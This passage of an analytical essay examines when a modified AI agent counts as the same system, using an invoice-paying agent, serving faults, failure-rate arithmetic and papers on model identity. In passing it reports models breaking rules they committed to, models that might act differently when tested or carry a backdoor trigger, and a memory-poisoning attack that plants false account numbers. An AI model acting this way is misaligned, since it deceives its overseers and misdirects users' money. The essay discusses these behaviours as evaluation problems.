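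An experiment with a different memory system shows how far behaviour can depend on the replaceable model. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a store of memories that an agent can keep when the model behind it changes. Halfway through a long test, the researchers switched the model that extracts and routes the memories from gpt-4.1-mini to the larger gpt-4.1, but kept the store. The system answered 95.4% of questions correctly in the second half, compared with 92.0% when it used the smaller model throughout and 95.7% when it used the larger one throughout. Its performance therefore rose almost to the larger model's level even though the memory store carried over, and anyone relying on the first-half record would have underestimated it.

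### The same weights on different servers

The model matters a great deal, but its weights are only part of the mechanism. Jason Clinton of Anthropic came close to treating them as the whole in April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. He replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, with the same temperature setting. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a reply that the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. He may well have been right about those complaints, but faults the following year showed that there were places where drift could happen.

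Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the three faults. None involved a change to a model's weights.

The routing fault began on 5 August 2025, when some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic raised the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. For customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud service, the peak was only 0.18%. A record from Amazon's service would have been a poor guide to what Anthropic's direct customers were getting, even though the model's name and weights were the same.

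On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers that use Google's TPU chips caused a different problem. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one according to a calculated probability. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and syntax errors in code.

The third fault was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a bug sometimes made that method drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked the bug. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, depending on factors such as which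 operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

These faults count against any test that looks only at weights, but they support a test of unchanged components that also covers the serving system. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem for weeks. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that they "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault followed a change to the serving system, so an Anthropic engineer comparing the components would have found a difference on the first day.

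Even with no fault and no change to the software, identical weights can produce different text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the server always choose the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

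The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at the same time. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were the same.

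This variation is less damaging to the argument than it sounds, because the argument requires a stable probability of failure, not identical text. Both accounts still have Feynman born in New York City. Small variations do sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. *LEDGER* reports three runs of each of two versions of its system, with nothing changed between runs. The verdict differed between runs on 12 of 512 questions for one version and 8 for the other, but overall accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point. The invoice company would have more to worry about if the agent failed more often when the servers were busy. A record from quiet months would then overstate the agent's reliability at the end of the financial year, and server load would have to count as one of the operating conditions.

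### The same software in a different rocket

An unchanged part can also fail because its surroundings have changed. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, where the software had worked well.

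The routine that failed aligned the device before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the countdown could restart quickly if it stopped at the last moment. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into an integer with a maximum size. The designers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the load on the computer and partly because they reasoned that the value could never grow too large. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds into the flight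 sequence. The computer running the routine shut down, as its specification required. The backup, an identical unit running identical software, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

In the earlier equation, *q* was the same for both rockets, because the software was certain to fail at a high enough horizontal velocity. The probability *P* of reaching such a velocity was practically zero on Ariane 4 and close to 1 on Ariane 5. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the problem. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it, but nobody ran one, and the device's specification did not include the new trajectory. The Inquiry Board found "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane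 4 had validated such equipment.

Ariane 5 as a whole was obviously a different rocket, as a defender of component identity can reply, but the engineers were relying on the record of one device, and the new rocket changed that device's operating conditions. Similarly, if the company keeps its agent's payment tool but replaces the model, the tool receives requests from a different source, perhaps including some that the old model would never have made.

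### Restoring one part

Companies often undo a bad update by restoring the earlier version, and they may assume that its earlier record applies again. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a case in which only one part is restored. The agent, built on gpt-4.1-mini, had a written self-description that told it to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be concise and decisive. The agent then went through a series of conversations in which users asked for speed and few caveats, and it could store these in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the careful self-description but left the memory in place.

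A second model scored the agent's advice on five tasks, including what to do about a suspicious payment. It scored the concise, decisive style on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Careful self-description, no memory | 2.0 |
| Decisive self-description, no memory | 7.0 |
| Decisive self-description, with memory | 7.0 |
| Careful self-description restored, memory kept | 5.4 |

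Tallam summarises this with a hysteresis ratio, hysteresis being the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. The ratio is the change that remained after the restoration, divided by the whole change:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the shift remained. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, as it used one family of models and five tasks written by hand. The stored conversations also contained direct requests to be quick and to leave out caveats, and the experiment did not include an agent that received the same requests but kept the careful self-description throughout. Such an agent might also have scored 5.4. If so, the remaining shift came from following users' stated preferences rather than mainly from the temporary change of self-description.

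Either way, the experiment is consistent with component identity. The restored agent had a memory that the original lacked, so by that criterion it was a different system, and it did behave differently. The result counts against the looser practice of restoring the prompt and assuming that the rest has returned to normal. If the invoice company restores January's prompt in December, it also has to check what the agent has stored since January.

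### A longer list, and what it costs

Defenders of component identity can accept all of these cases and respond by requiring more to stay unchanged. Their list can include the serving software, memory, credentials and hardware, along with the settings that Karvonen and colleagues include in their specification of how a model should run, such as numerical precision and the random seed. They can also require fixed operating conditions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, comes close to this. Under it, evidence is valid only for the configuration, conditions and period in which it was produced. Each entry in its register lists the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and several other parts, together with the tested conditions and a review date.

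With a complete list and fixed conditions, the argument is very hard to fault, because the third step is then simple arithmetic. But almost nothing in use would meet the requirement for long. According to Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints, Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between 10 and 20 April 2026. The invoice agent handles about 137 invoices a day. If the company updated it at that pace, the agent would process roughly 90 invoices between versions.

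Suppose an agent's record stops counting after every update, and the agent completes *m* tasks between updates. By the rule of three, even a run with no failures can't bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 3/*m*. With 90 invoices between updates, that bound is 3.3%, which is higher than the 2% the agent actually achieved. With weekly updates, it is about 0.3%. To show that no more than 0.1% of payments go to the wrong account, the company would need three weeks with no updates and no errors. If memory is one of the components that must stay unchanged and the agent saves a note every day, the company can never show this.

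Keeping the serving conditions fixed also slows the system. In a speed test by Thinking Machines with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the best version that gave repeatable answers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues report in *LLM-42* that the simplest alternative, no longer grouping requests into changing batches, severely reduces how much work a server can do. A company that rents its model usually cannot make the vendor adopt either measure.

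The strict rule could make agents less safe. If an agent loses its permission to work without review after any change, the company has a reason to postpone a security patch or leave a known bug in place. Anthropic's engineers improved Claude when they corrected the routing fault in September 2025, but the strict rule would have voided Claude's record for the correction as well as for the fault.

The frameworks with the longest lists do not apply the rule in this form. *R-BED* ranks the consequences of a change from none, to human review, to a new test. Hsu and colleagues also want to distinguish between changes that void an agent's profile, changes that call for partial retesting, and changes that make no difference. Both therefore depend on a judgement about which changes are likely to affect how the agent fails. A hash mismatch does not help with that judgement, because it looks the same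 for a corrected comma as for a new model.

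## The case for requiring indistinguishable failures

Supporters of behavioural equivalence think the company should judge a change by its effect on how the agent fails. The company let the invoice agent pay without review because the agent rarely failed and its failures cost little. If a replacement fails as often, in the same ways and with the same harm, the company loses no more than before. The company then has no reason to treat the two agents differently, even if they share no components.

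A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Let *r*ₖ be the rate of failures of kind *k*, and let *h*ₖ be the average cost of one such failure. The expected cost of failures per invoice is

*L* = Σ *r*ₖ *h*ₖ.

Suppose a needless stop costs $5 of a clerk's time, a wrong amount costs $50 to put right, and a payment to the wrong account loses $2,000. For the original agent,

*L* = 0.015 × 5 + 0.004 × 50 + 0.001 × 2,000 ≈ $2.28.

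If a clerk's check of an invoice costs $4 and catches every error, the company saves money by letting the agent work alone when the agent's errors would cost less than $4 per invoice on average. The agent's components matter to this calculation only because they affect the failure rates, so if two agents have the same rate for every kind of failure, the company should make the same decision about both.

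This requirement handles some cases that were awkward for component identity. The company can correct a comma and still rely on the agent's record, provided the failures stay the same. A record of Claude's work from July 2025 would have been a poor guide during the serving faults of August and September, although the weights had not changed, and a good guide again after the repair. The requirement concerns how agents actually fail. Whether a company can discover this through testing, and whether the results hold outside the tests, are separate problems.

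Users may already think about chatbots in a similar way. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, suggests that continuity of character may matter independently of continuity in whatever underlies it.

A company can adopt the behavioural test in its written policy and still not apply it. In *Operational Identity*, Case (2026) examines record systems whose software follows a different rule of sameness from the one the organisation has declared. For example, if the version number goes up with every edit to a text, the software separates versions that the declared rule counts as the same. The invoice company would have this problem if its policy let equivalent versions share a record but its dashboard restarted the failure count with every new version number.

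### Ferrario's theory

Ferrario has developed a full theory on which an AI system's identity depends on what it does and how well, regardless of its parts. He starts from Carrara and Vermaas's *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds* (2008), which answers an objection from Wiggins. Wiggins thought that function is too coarse to define a real kind of thing, since clocks, for example, can have quite different mechanisms and materials. Carrara and Vermaas reply that we can combine function with other features, and they call the combination "function+".

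Carrara and Vermaas suggest two such features from engineering. An artefact's operational principle is how its parts work together to achieve its purpose, such as how a wing's shape generates lift when the wing is tilted to the airstream. Its normal configuration is the arrangement that engineers generally agree is best for that purpose, such as four wheels and a front-mounted, liquid-cooled engine in a car. Two artefacts that share both features are "technologically identical", so two aeroplanes can be technologically identical even if they have different numbers of seats. Carrara and Vermaas favour a stricter test, physical identity, for deciding when experts would class two artefacts together, but Ferrario builds on technological identity.

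An example from Carrara and Vermaas shows that identical parts are not enough either. A chemical plant contains two identical lengths of pipe, one carrying fluid and the other holding the structure together. The pipes belong to different kinds on two of the four accounts of function they consider. An engineer could add that years without a leak in the first pipe are little evidence of how much weight the second can bear.

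AI systems do not fit this scheme neatly, because developers keep retraining them and there is no standard way to build, say, a spam filter. Ferrario therefore uses trustworthiness as the operational principle and accepts any configuration that meets the requirements equally well. His theory has three elements:

- The techno-function is what the designers built the system to do, for example to predict a credit score from financial data.
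- The trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments, or "contracts", that the system must keep in order to work properly. Accuracy above 90% could be one, and a limit on false positives across demographic groups another.
- The trustworthiness level, τ(*t*), is a single number for how well the system keeps those commitments at time *t*.

In his simplest example, the only commitment is accuracy above 90%. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if between 70% and 90%, and 0 if below 70%.

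Ferrario then gives one criterion for identity at a single time and one for identity over time. Systems *x* and *y* are the same at time *t* if and only if they have the same techno-function, the same profile, and

τₓ(*t*) = τᵧ(*t*).

A system *x* persists from *t*₁ to *t*₂ if and only if it has the same techno-function and profile at both times, and

τₓ(*t*₁) = τₓ(*t*₂).

The levels must be equal, not merely close, because closeness is not transitive. But the level function has steps, so systems with different failure rates can have the same level. By the simple function above, the invoice agent has level 1, and so would a version that failed on 9% of invoices. Ferrario's criterion would count them as the same system, although the new version would fail more than four times as often as the old record would lead people to expect.

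### The parcel sorters and the fitness app

Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines that start work in a warehouse on the same day. They have the same function and profile but use different deep learning models to classify parcels and control the track switches. By his criterion, they are the same system whenever their levels are equal, even if one is more accurate and the other safer. He adds that the managers find this hard to accept because the machines differ so much in design and maintenance costs.

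The managers have a better reason for doubt, which is that two machines can be equally good overall but fail in different ways. Suppose the first machine missorts 1% of parcels and the second 2%, but the second makes up for this by stopping more reliably when somebody reaches into it. The warehouse might be right to trust them equally, but it would be wrong to use the first machine's record to predict how many parcels the second will missort.

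In another of Ferrario's examples, a company sells an app that creates workout plans. A bug gives some users less effective plans, and the app's level falls. Engineers replace the model and the features it uses but keep the profile, and tests show the level is back where it started. The marketing team wants to relaunch the app as a new product with a higher subscription fee. Ferrario thinks this is justified, "at least metaphysically", because the app did not persist.

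His formula gives the opposite answer. Let *t*₁ be a day before the decline and *t*₂ a day after the overhaul. The app still creates workout plans, the engineers kept its profile, and its level is the same on both days. All the conditions hold, so by his formula the app persisted. The formula gives a different result only if one of the days falls during the decline.

Ferrario could get his verdict by requiring the level to stay constant throughout the period. He writes that the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two times, and he compares a restored system to a reassembled watch, which he considers a new watch made of the old parts. But his formula does not include the path, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) restates the criterion as a comparison of only two times. An appendix to the earlier paper explains that a rule requiring levels to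 stay *close* over an interval would not be transitive, but he could have added a rule requiring them to stay *equal*, which would be.

Ferrario could also define the techno-function more narrowly. He allows a function to be as specific as "predict X using data Y and model Z", and under that description the overhauled app has a new function. But then replacing the model always creates a new system, which comes close to requiring unchanged components.

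The formula is more useful than the verdict to someone deciding whether to rely on the restored app. If the app works as well as it did originally, its good months before the bug are still relevant. The bad months belong in the record too, because they are evidence of how often the app goes wrong and how long its makers take to notice.

### Four strengths of equivalence

"Fails in the same way" can mean several things. Let *q*ₖ(*x*) be the probability that the agent has a failure of kind *k* on task *x*. The rate *r*ₖ is the average of *q*ₖ(*x*) over the tasks the agent receives. The table lists four requirements, from weakest to strongest.

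| What must match | Exact requirement | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The sum of all *r*ₖ is the same | Which mistakes the agent makes |
| Failure distribution | Each *r*ₖ is the same | Which invoices it gets wrong |
| Failures on the same inputs | Each *q*ₖ(*x*) is the same for every task | How it words or carries out successful work |
| Distribution of all outputs | For every task, each possible output is equally likely | Only what the outputs do not reveal, such as the components |

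Under the same operating conditions, a pair of agents that meets one requirement also meets all the weaker ones.

Suppose the company has clerks check the agent with the new model while it handles 10,000 invoices. It fails on 200, the same number as the old agent.

| Kind of failure | Old agent | New agent | Cost of each | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop | 150 | 100 | $5 | $750 | $500 |
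| Wrong amount | 40 | 40 | $50 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Wrong account | 10 | 60 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| All failures | 200 | 200 | | $22,750 | $122,500 |

The new agent's failures cost $12.25 per invoice, more than the $4 for a clerk's check. The company should therefore stop letting the agent pay invoices without review, even though its failure rate is still 2%. If the two agents had the same mix of failures, a difference this large between them would occur by chance less than once in a billion comparisons.

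Requiring the same failure distribution rules out the new agent, because payments to the wrong account have risen from 0.1% to 0.6%. How much else it rules out depends on how finely the company divides its failures. A different replacement could match the old agent's counts of 150, 40 and 10 exactly and still fail on different payments. If the old agent's 10 misdirected payments all went to suppliers that had just changed banks, and the replacement's 10 are scattered among other suppliers, clerks who check only the first group will catch none of the new errors. The company will notice this difference only if it counts payments to suppliers that have just changed banks as a separate kind of task.

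Researchers who study model updates use the negative flip rate to measure whether two versions fail on the same inputs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a negative flip as a question that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. The rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that flip. If two versions of the invoice agent process the same 10,000 invoices and each fails on 200, but only 120 of those failures are shared, then the new version fails on 80 invoices that the old one got right. The negative flip rate is 80/9,800, or 0.8%. The new version also gets right 80 invoices that the old one failed on, so the overall failure rate stays at 2%.

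The study uses settings that make each model's answers reproducible. Working agents are less predictable, and some results flip between runs of the same version, as they did with *LEDGER*. A company should therefore compare the results that flip between versions with those that flip between two runs of the old version.

If two versions of an agent have the same probability of failing on each possible invoice, they will have the same failure rate whichever invoices arrive. Versions that match only on average may start failing at different rates when the company buys a foreign subsidiary, because one of them may be much worse at foreign invoices.

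**Same distribution of all outputs.** This is the only one of the four that does not depend on a definition of failure, so it also covers mistakes nobody has thought to define. But an agent would fail it by signing its emails "Kind regards" instead of "Best wishes". That change gives the company no reason to bring back the clerks, unless another program reads the emails and expects certain words.

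The second requirement is enough for the decision about payments as long as the operating conditions stay the same and the company separates both failures with different costs and tasks with different checks.

### How agent-identity benchmarks measure sameness

Several recent benchmarks test whether an agent stays the same, but most don't measure its failures at work. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett examine an agent's descriptions of itself and test whether it remembers earlier turns, answers paraphrased questions consistently and recovers after a misleading prompt. These scores were a poor guide to performance. In almost every condition, the agents scored zero for stating their expected name and role, yet some planned well. In one experiment, an agent scored perfectly on persistence both with and without a system for retrieving memories, but it planned worse with the system.

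*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) suggests one reason why self-description is weak evidence. It distinguishes two persistence scores. The weak score is the share of time windows in which each element of the agent's identity, such as its role or a safety rule, is active at some point. The strong score counts only windows in which all the elements are active at the same step. The invoice agent could have the rule about matching orders active at one step and the warning about a supplier's new bank active at another, but never both when it decides to pay. It would recite each correctly if asked, but still send the money to the wrong account.

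*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) compares agents with a written identity contract instead of with an earlier version. The contract includes the agent's name, mission, values and "parent", the identity it descends from. All 48 agents tested named their parent when asked directly, but only one mentioned it in a general self-portrait. In a follow-up, agents gave the parent's name for 7 of 8 profiles in each of two conditions, but a different profile failed each time, so the equal totals hid different failures. When two AI judges graded the same 768 responses, their average scores differed by 12.5 percentage points, so a company that changed both its agent and its judge could attribute a difference in scores to the wrong change.

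Two further proposals concern an agent's general manner. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) looks for early signs that an agent is losing its distinctive voice, and counts answers that are "correct in content, hollow in voice" as drift. An invoice agent could drift in this sense without making more mistakes. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes an "identity hash" of an agent's average behaviour on a fixed set of probing inputs. The smallest random variation would completely change an ordinary cryptographic hash, so the method needs a representation that stays similar when behaviour does. Averaging can also hide differences, because an agent that is sometimes reckless and sometimes overcautious may look the same as one that is consistently moderate.

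Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the invoice company's problem in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same instructions, description of a rule-abiding assistant and memories of resisting pressure. The models then faced workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields, followed by pushback against their choice. Kang and colleagues ran each configuration twice to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. They counted a change of model as drift if the difference in compliance was larger than this variation and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

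| Models compared | Difference in compliance | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 | Drift |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 | Drift |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 | No drift |

Asking the models would have revealed none of this. In all 5,760 runs, the model first made a strong commitment to follow the rules, but GLM then broke them in 6.2% of its runs in the standard set-up.

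The conclusion about GLM and DeepSeek is less certain than the other two. The interval for that pair includes a difference of 3.5 points, which is larger than the 2.5 points that counted as drift between Gemma and DeepSeek. The experiment did not detect a difference, but that does not show the two models are equivalent. It also tested only whether their overall compliance rates matched, which is the weakest of the four requirements, so the two models may have broken the rules in different cases.

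### When the new agent is better

Gemma complied with the rules 97.1% of the time, and GLM 93.8%. A company that replaced GLM with Gemma would presumably be pleased, but Kang and colleagues count the improvement as drift, just as they would count a decline. Under Ferrario's formula, too, a system whose level rises from 0.5 to 1 has not persisted. If trust depends on sameness, a company would therefore have to withdraw its trust from an agent because the agent had improved.

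Supporters of the behavioural test can reply that the company should require the new version to be no worse, rather than the same. It would then ask whether, for every kind of failure *k*,

*r*ₖ(new) ≤ *r*ₖ(old) + δₖ,

where δₖ is the largest increase it will accept for that kind. An assessor could also state how probable it is that the new version is no worse.

This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the claim about identity. Identity holds in both directions, while "no worse than" may hold in only one. The old record also changes from an estimate of the failure rate to an upper limit on it. Suppose an improved version halves every kind of failure, to 75 needless stops, 20 wrong amounts and 5 wrong accounts. A manager who planned the clerks' work using the old 2% would now hire too many. But 2% is still a valid upper limit, which is all the company needs to leave the permission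 in place.

The requirement has to apply to each kind of failure separately. A version that failed on only 100 invoices but sent 30 payments to the wrong account would halve the overall failure rate while tripling the number of the most expensive mistakes.

### What a single score can hide

Ferrario's level is a single number, so it can hide a change in the mix of failures. Ferrario defends this in his 2026 paper, arguing that a regulator who responded to every small decline in accuracy, fairness or explainability would raise many needless alarms. He wants AI to have something like car safety ratings, which combine many checks into one judgement. Systems would sit on plateaus of high, medium or low trustworthiness, and a temporary decline in one quality would be tolerable if the others stayed high.

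He cites Rabanser and colleagues as an example of such a score, although they keep safety out of their overall figure. Their severity weights show how easily a total can hide a change in the mix. With the same weights as before, the original agent's failures add up to

150 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 = 67.5.

An agent with 30 needless stops, 40 wrong amounts and 40 wrong accounts gets the same total:

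30 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.5 + 40 × 1 = 67.5.

The modified agent's failure rate is only 1.1%, and its weighted score has not changed, but it sends four times as many payments to the wrong account. At the costs given earlier, its failures come to about $8.20 per invoice, so clerks should be checking its work.

Better weights would solve this case, but people with different interests will want different weights. Ferrario describes a vendor that offers airports two equally accurate biometric systems, one faster than the other. The vendor uses an index that includes speed to justify a higher price for the faster system. Airport officials reply that passengers are queuing anyway, so speed makes no difference. Although they agree on how the systems behave, they disagree about whether speed belongs in the score.

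Ferrario answers that providers should publish and justify their weights. His plateaus could also include a floor, although he does not propose one for this purpose. The invoice company could decide that no agent stays on the top plateau if it sends more than 0.2% of payments to the wrong account, however well it does otherwise. The original agent would stay there, but the agents with 40 and 60 misdirected payments would not. The company should set the floor before it sees a new version's results, or it may be tempted to choose one that the new version clears.

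## The case that neither criterion identifies the system

Component identity and behavioural equivalence both assume that something makes a modified agent the same system. Glukhov (2026) disputes this in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. He argues that neither a trained model's behaviour nor its internal structure settles which model it is. People can still call two models the same, but they are then applying a rule of their own choosing, which they rarely state.

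### Untested invoices

Glukhov objects to using equivalent behaviour as the criterion because tests cover only some inputs. Two models that give the same answers on a million invoices may still differ on the next one. He appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. For any finite set of tested invoices, then, there are networks that agree on all of them and disagree elsewhere. Testing can therefore reveal a difference between two models but can't prove that they behave identically.

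Matching results also don't show how each agent produced them. *Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents*, an abstract from the same conference, points out that the same success rate can fit several incompatible explanations of how an agent plans or calls its tools. One version of the invoice agent might compare every line with the order, while another relies on regular suppliers nearly always billing correctly. Both would pass the same tests as long as no regular supplier overcharged.

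Glukhov contrasts this with ordinary software, which he thinks people can in principle test completely. The contrast is weaker than he suggests. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and nobody tests them all. Engineers trust it because they can read and reason about the code, which they can't yet do for a large neural network.

He is right that testing cannot prove two models equal on every input. But the company doesn't need that proof to decide about payments. Let *d* be the probability that, on an invoice drawn at random from the operating conditions, one version succeeds and the other fails. Then

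|*p*(A) − *p*(B)| ≤ *d*,

because any gap between the failure rates has to come from invoices on which only one version fails. Suppose the company runs both versions on 3,000 randomly chosen invoices and they succeed and fail on exactly the same ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on *d* is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the failure rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The company still knows nothing about any particular untested invoice. It does know that invoices on which the versions differ are rare. This calculation assumes nothing about what either model computes, so the universal approximation theorem does not affect it. Glukhov himself says that the correctness of learned systems is "assessed statistically".

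The random draw is essential, though. He worries that somebody could modify a model so that it passes every test but misbehaves on one particular input. A fraudster who knows that input will send it deliberately, so its rarity among honest suppliers' invoices no longer helps. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The objection is therefore strong where an opponent chooses the inputs, and much weaker for ordinary suppliers' invoices.

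### Six different numbers, one function

The objection to structure is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. A very small network is enough to show this. It takes an invoice total *a* and an order total *b*, and produces a mismatch score that counts an overcharge three times as heavily as an undercharge. Between input and output it has two hidden units, which do the intermediate calculations:

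*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

score = 3*h*₁ + *h*₂

If the invoice is for $120 and the order for $100, then *h*₁ is 20, *h*₂ is 0 and the score is 60. Now swap the two hidden units, together with the weights leading into and out of them:

*h*₁ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

score = *h*₁ + 3*h*₂

This time *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 20, and the score is still 60. The two networks agree on every possible pair of totals, because they do the same calculations in a different order. Their stored weights look like this:

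| Network | Weights into *h*₁ | Weights into *h*₂ | Weights out of *h*₁ and *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Swapped | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 3 |

All six numbers have changed. The two files would have different hashes, yet no test of the outputs could tell the networks apart.

A layer of *n* hidden units has *n*! possible orders. Ten units have 3,628,800, and every further layer multiplies the total. Other changes, such as rotations, are continuous. Many models compare two lists of numbers by their dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), whose dot product is also 24. Rotating both by any other angle also leaves the dot product unchanged, so infinitely many internal representations give the same behaviour.

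Identifying a model by its structure therefore requires what Glukhov calls a "gauge fix", a rule for picking one of the equivalent sets of weights. For the small network, the rule could be to list the unit with the larger outgoing weight first. This turns the swapped network back into the original, so the hashes match.

All this shows that unchanged weights are not necessary for unchanged behaviour, but they are still sufficient, because a given set of weights in a given architecture computes one function, apart from the small rounding effects that Thinking Machines found. The case for requiring unchanged components depends only on a matching hash showing that the model has not changed. A mismatch could in theory come from a harmless shuffle of the weights, but in practice it usually means that a developer has trained the model further, which is a good reason to check how it now fails.

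### Saying what counts as the same

Glukhov's practical demand still holds despite these replies. Anyone who calls two models the same should state the equivalence relation they are using and how much difference they will tolerate. If the claim is about behaviour, they should also say which inputs it covers. Without such a statement, he would treat similar test scores only as evidence that both models are adequate for the task. He also applies the demand to training, so a developer who identifies a model by the process that produced it still has to say when two training runs count as producing the same system.

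Whether a modified system counts as the same system can depend on the criterion used. A model compressed to save memory may behave like the original, within some tolerance, but differ from it in structure. One proposal is therefore to use a hierarchy of equivalence relations instead of a single notion of identity.

For invoices from current domestic suppliers, the invoice company could count a new version as the same if its rate of needless stops is within 0.5 percentage points of the original's, its rate of wrong amounts within 0.1 points and its rate of wrong accounts within 0.05 points. If the company then bought a foreign subsidiary, a manager could see that the rule does not cover the subsidiary's invoices. Tolerances are not transitive, so the rule has to compare each new version with the original, and it is not strictly the equivalence relation that Glukhov asks for.

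Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) seem to take the opposite view in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, because they treat a model's identity as something people can verify empirically. They start from computer security, where a report of a flaw names the exact software versions affected. AI model names are less informative. GPT-4o kept the same name in April 2025 when an OpenAI update made it unusually agreeable and when the company reversed that update within four days.

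Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two parts: that some configuration had a certain property, and that people who use the model's name now reach that configuration. The claim is "bound" if the name reliably leads to that configuration for the period and users in question. Otherwise it is "unbound", which means it may be true of the system tested, but nobody can tell which system that was. They examined the fingerprint that OpenAI supplies to help customers notice configuration changes. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found no name stable enough to bind a claim, even among the dated snapshots that customers use to pin a version.

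The disagreement with Glukhov is smaller than it looks. Their definition treats a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. Which differences are material is a convention the company has to set, but once it has, whether two configurations differ materially is a matter of fact.

An unbound record can still be useful. Suppose a vendor always sends a tenth of the company's invoices to one configuration and the rest to another, without saying so. The 2% then describes the mixture rather than either configuration, and it remains a good estimate as long as the mixture stays the same.

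### Agents with nothing to lose

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) goes further, concluding that language model agents cannot ground a reputation at all. The paper is mainly about open markets, where a user has to decide whether to give work to an unfamiliar agent. In such a market, reputation informs strangers about past conduct and serves as a means of punishing bad conduct, as when a driver with low ratings loses access to Uber's passengers.

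Hu and colleagues think agents are unsuited to both. An agent is made of modules, and its operator can change any of them while keeping the agent's name. A new prompt can give it a different character. Its weights do not change with experience, so it learns from a punishment only if somebody stores the lesson in its memory, where somebody else can delete it. Copying an agent also costs almost nothing. The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Hu and colleagues compare an agent's rating to a credit score for someone with the disorder, because the score belongs to a name and the behaviour behind the name can change from one meeting to the next.

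An operator could exploit this by putting a cheaper model behind a well-rated name, or by dropping a badly rated name and starting again. An agent could also earn good ratings on thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and then cheat on a valuable one. Outsiders can interfere too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. A fraudster might use a similar attack to give the invoice agent a new account number for a supplier.

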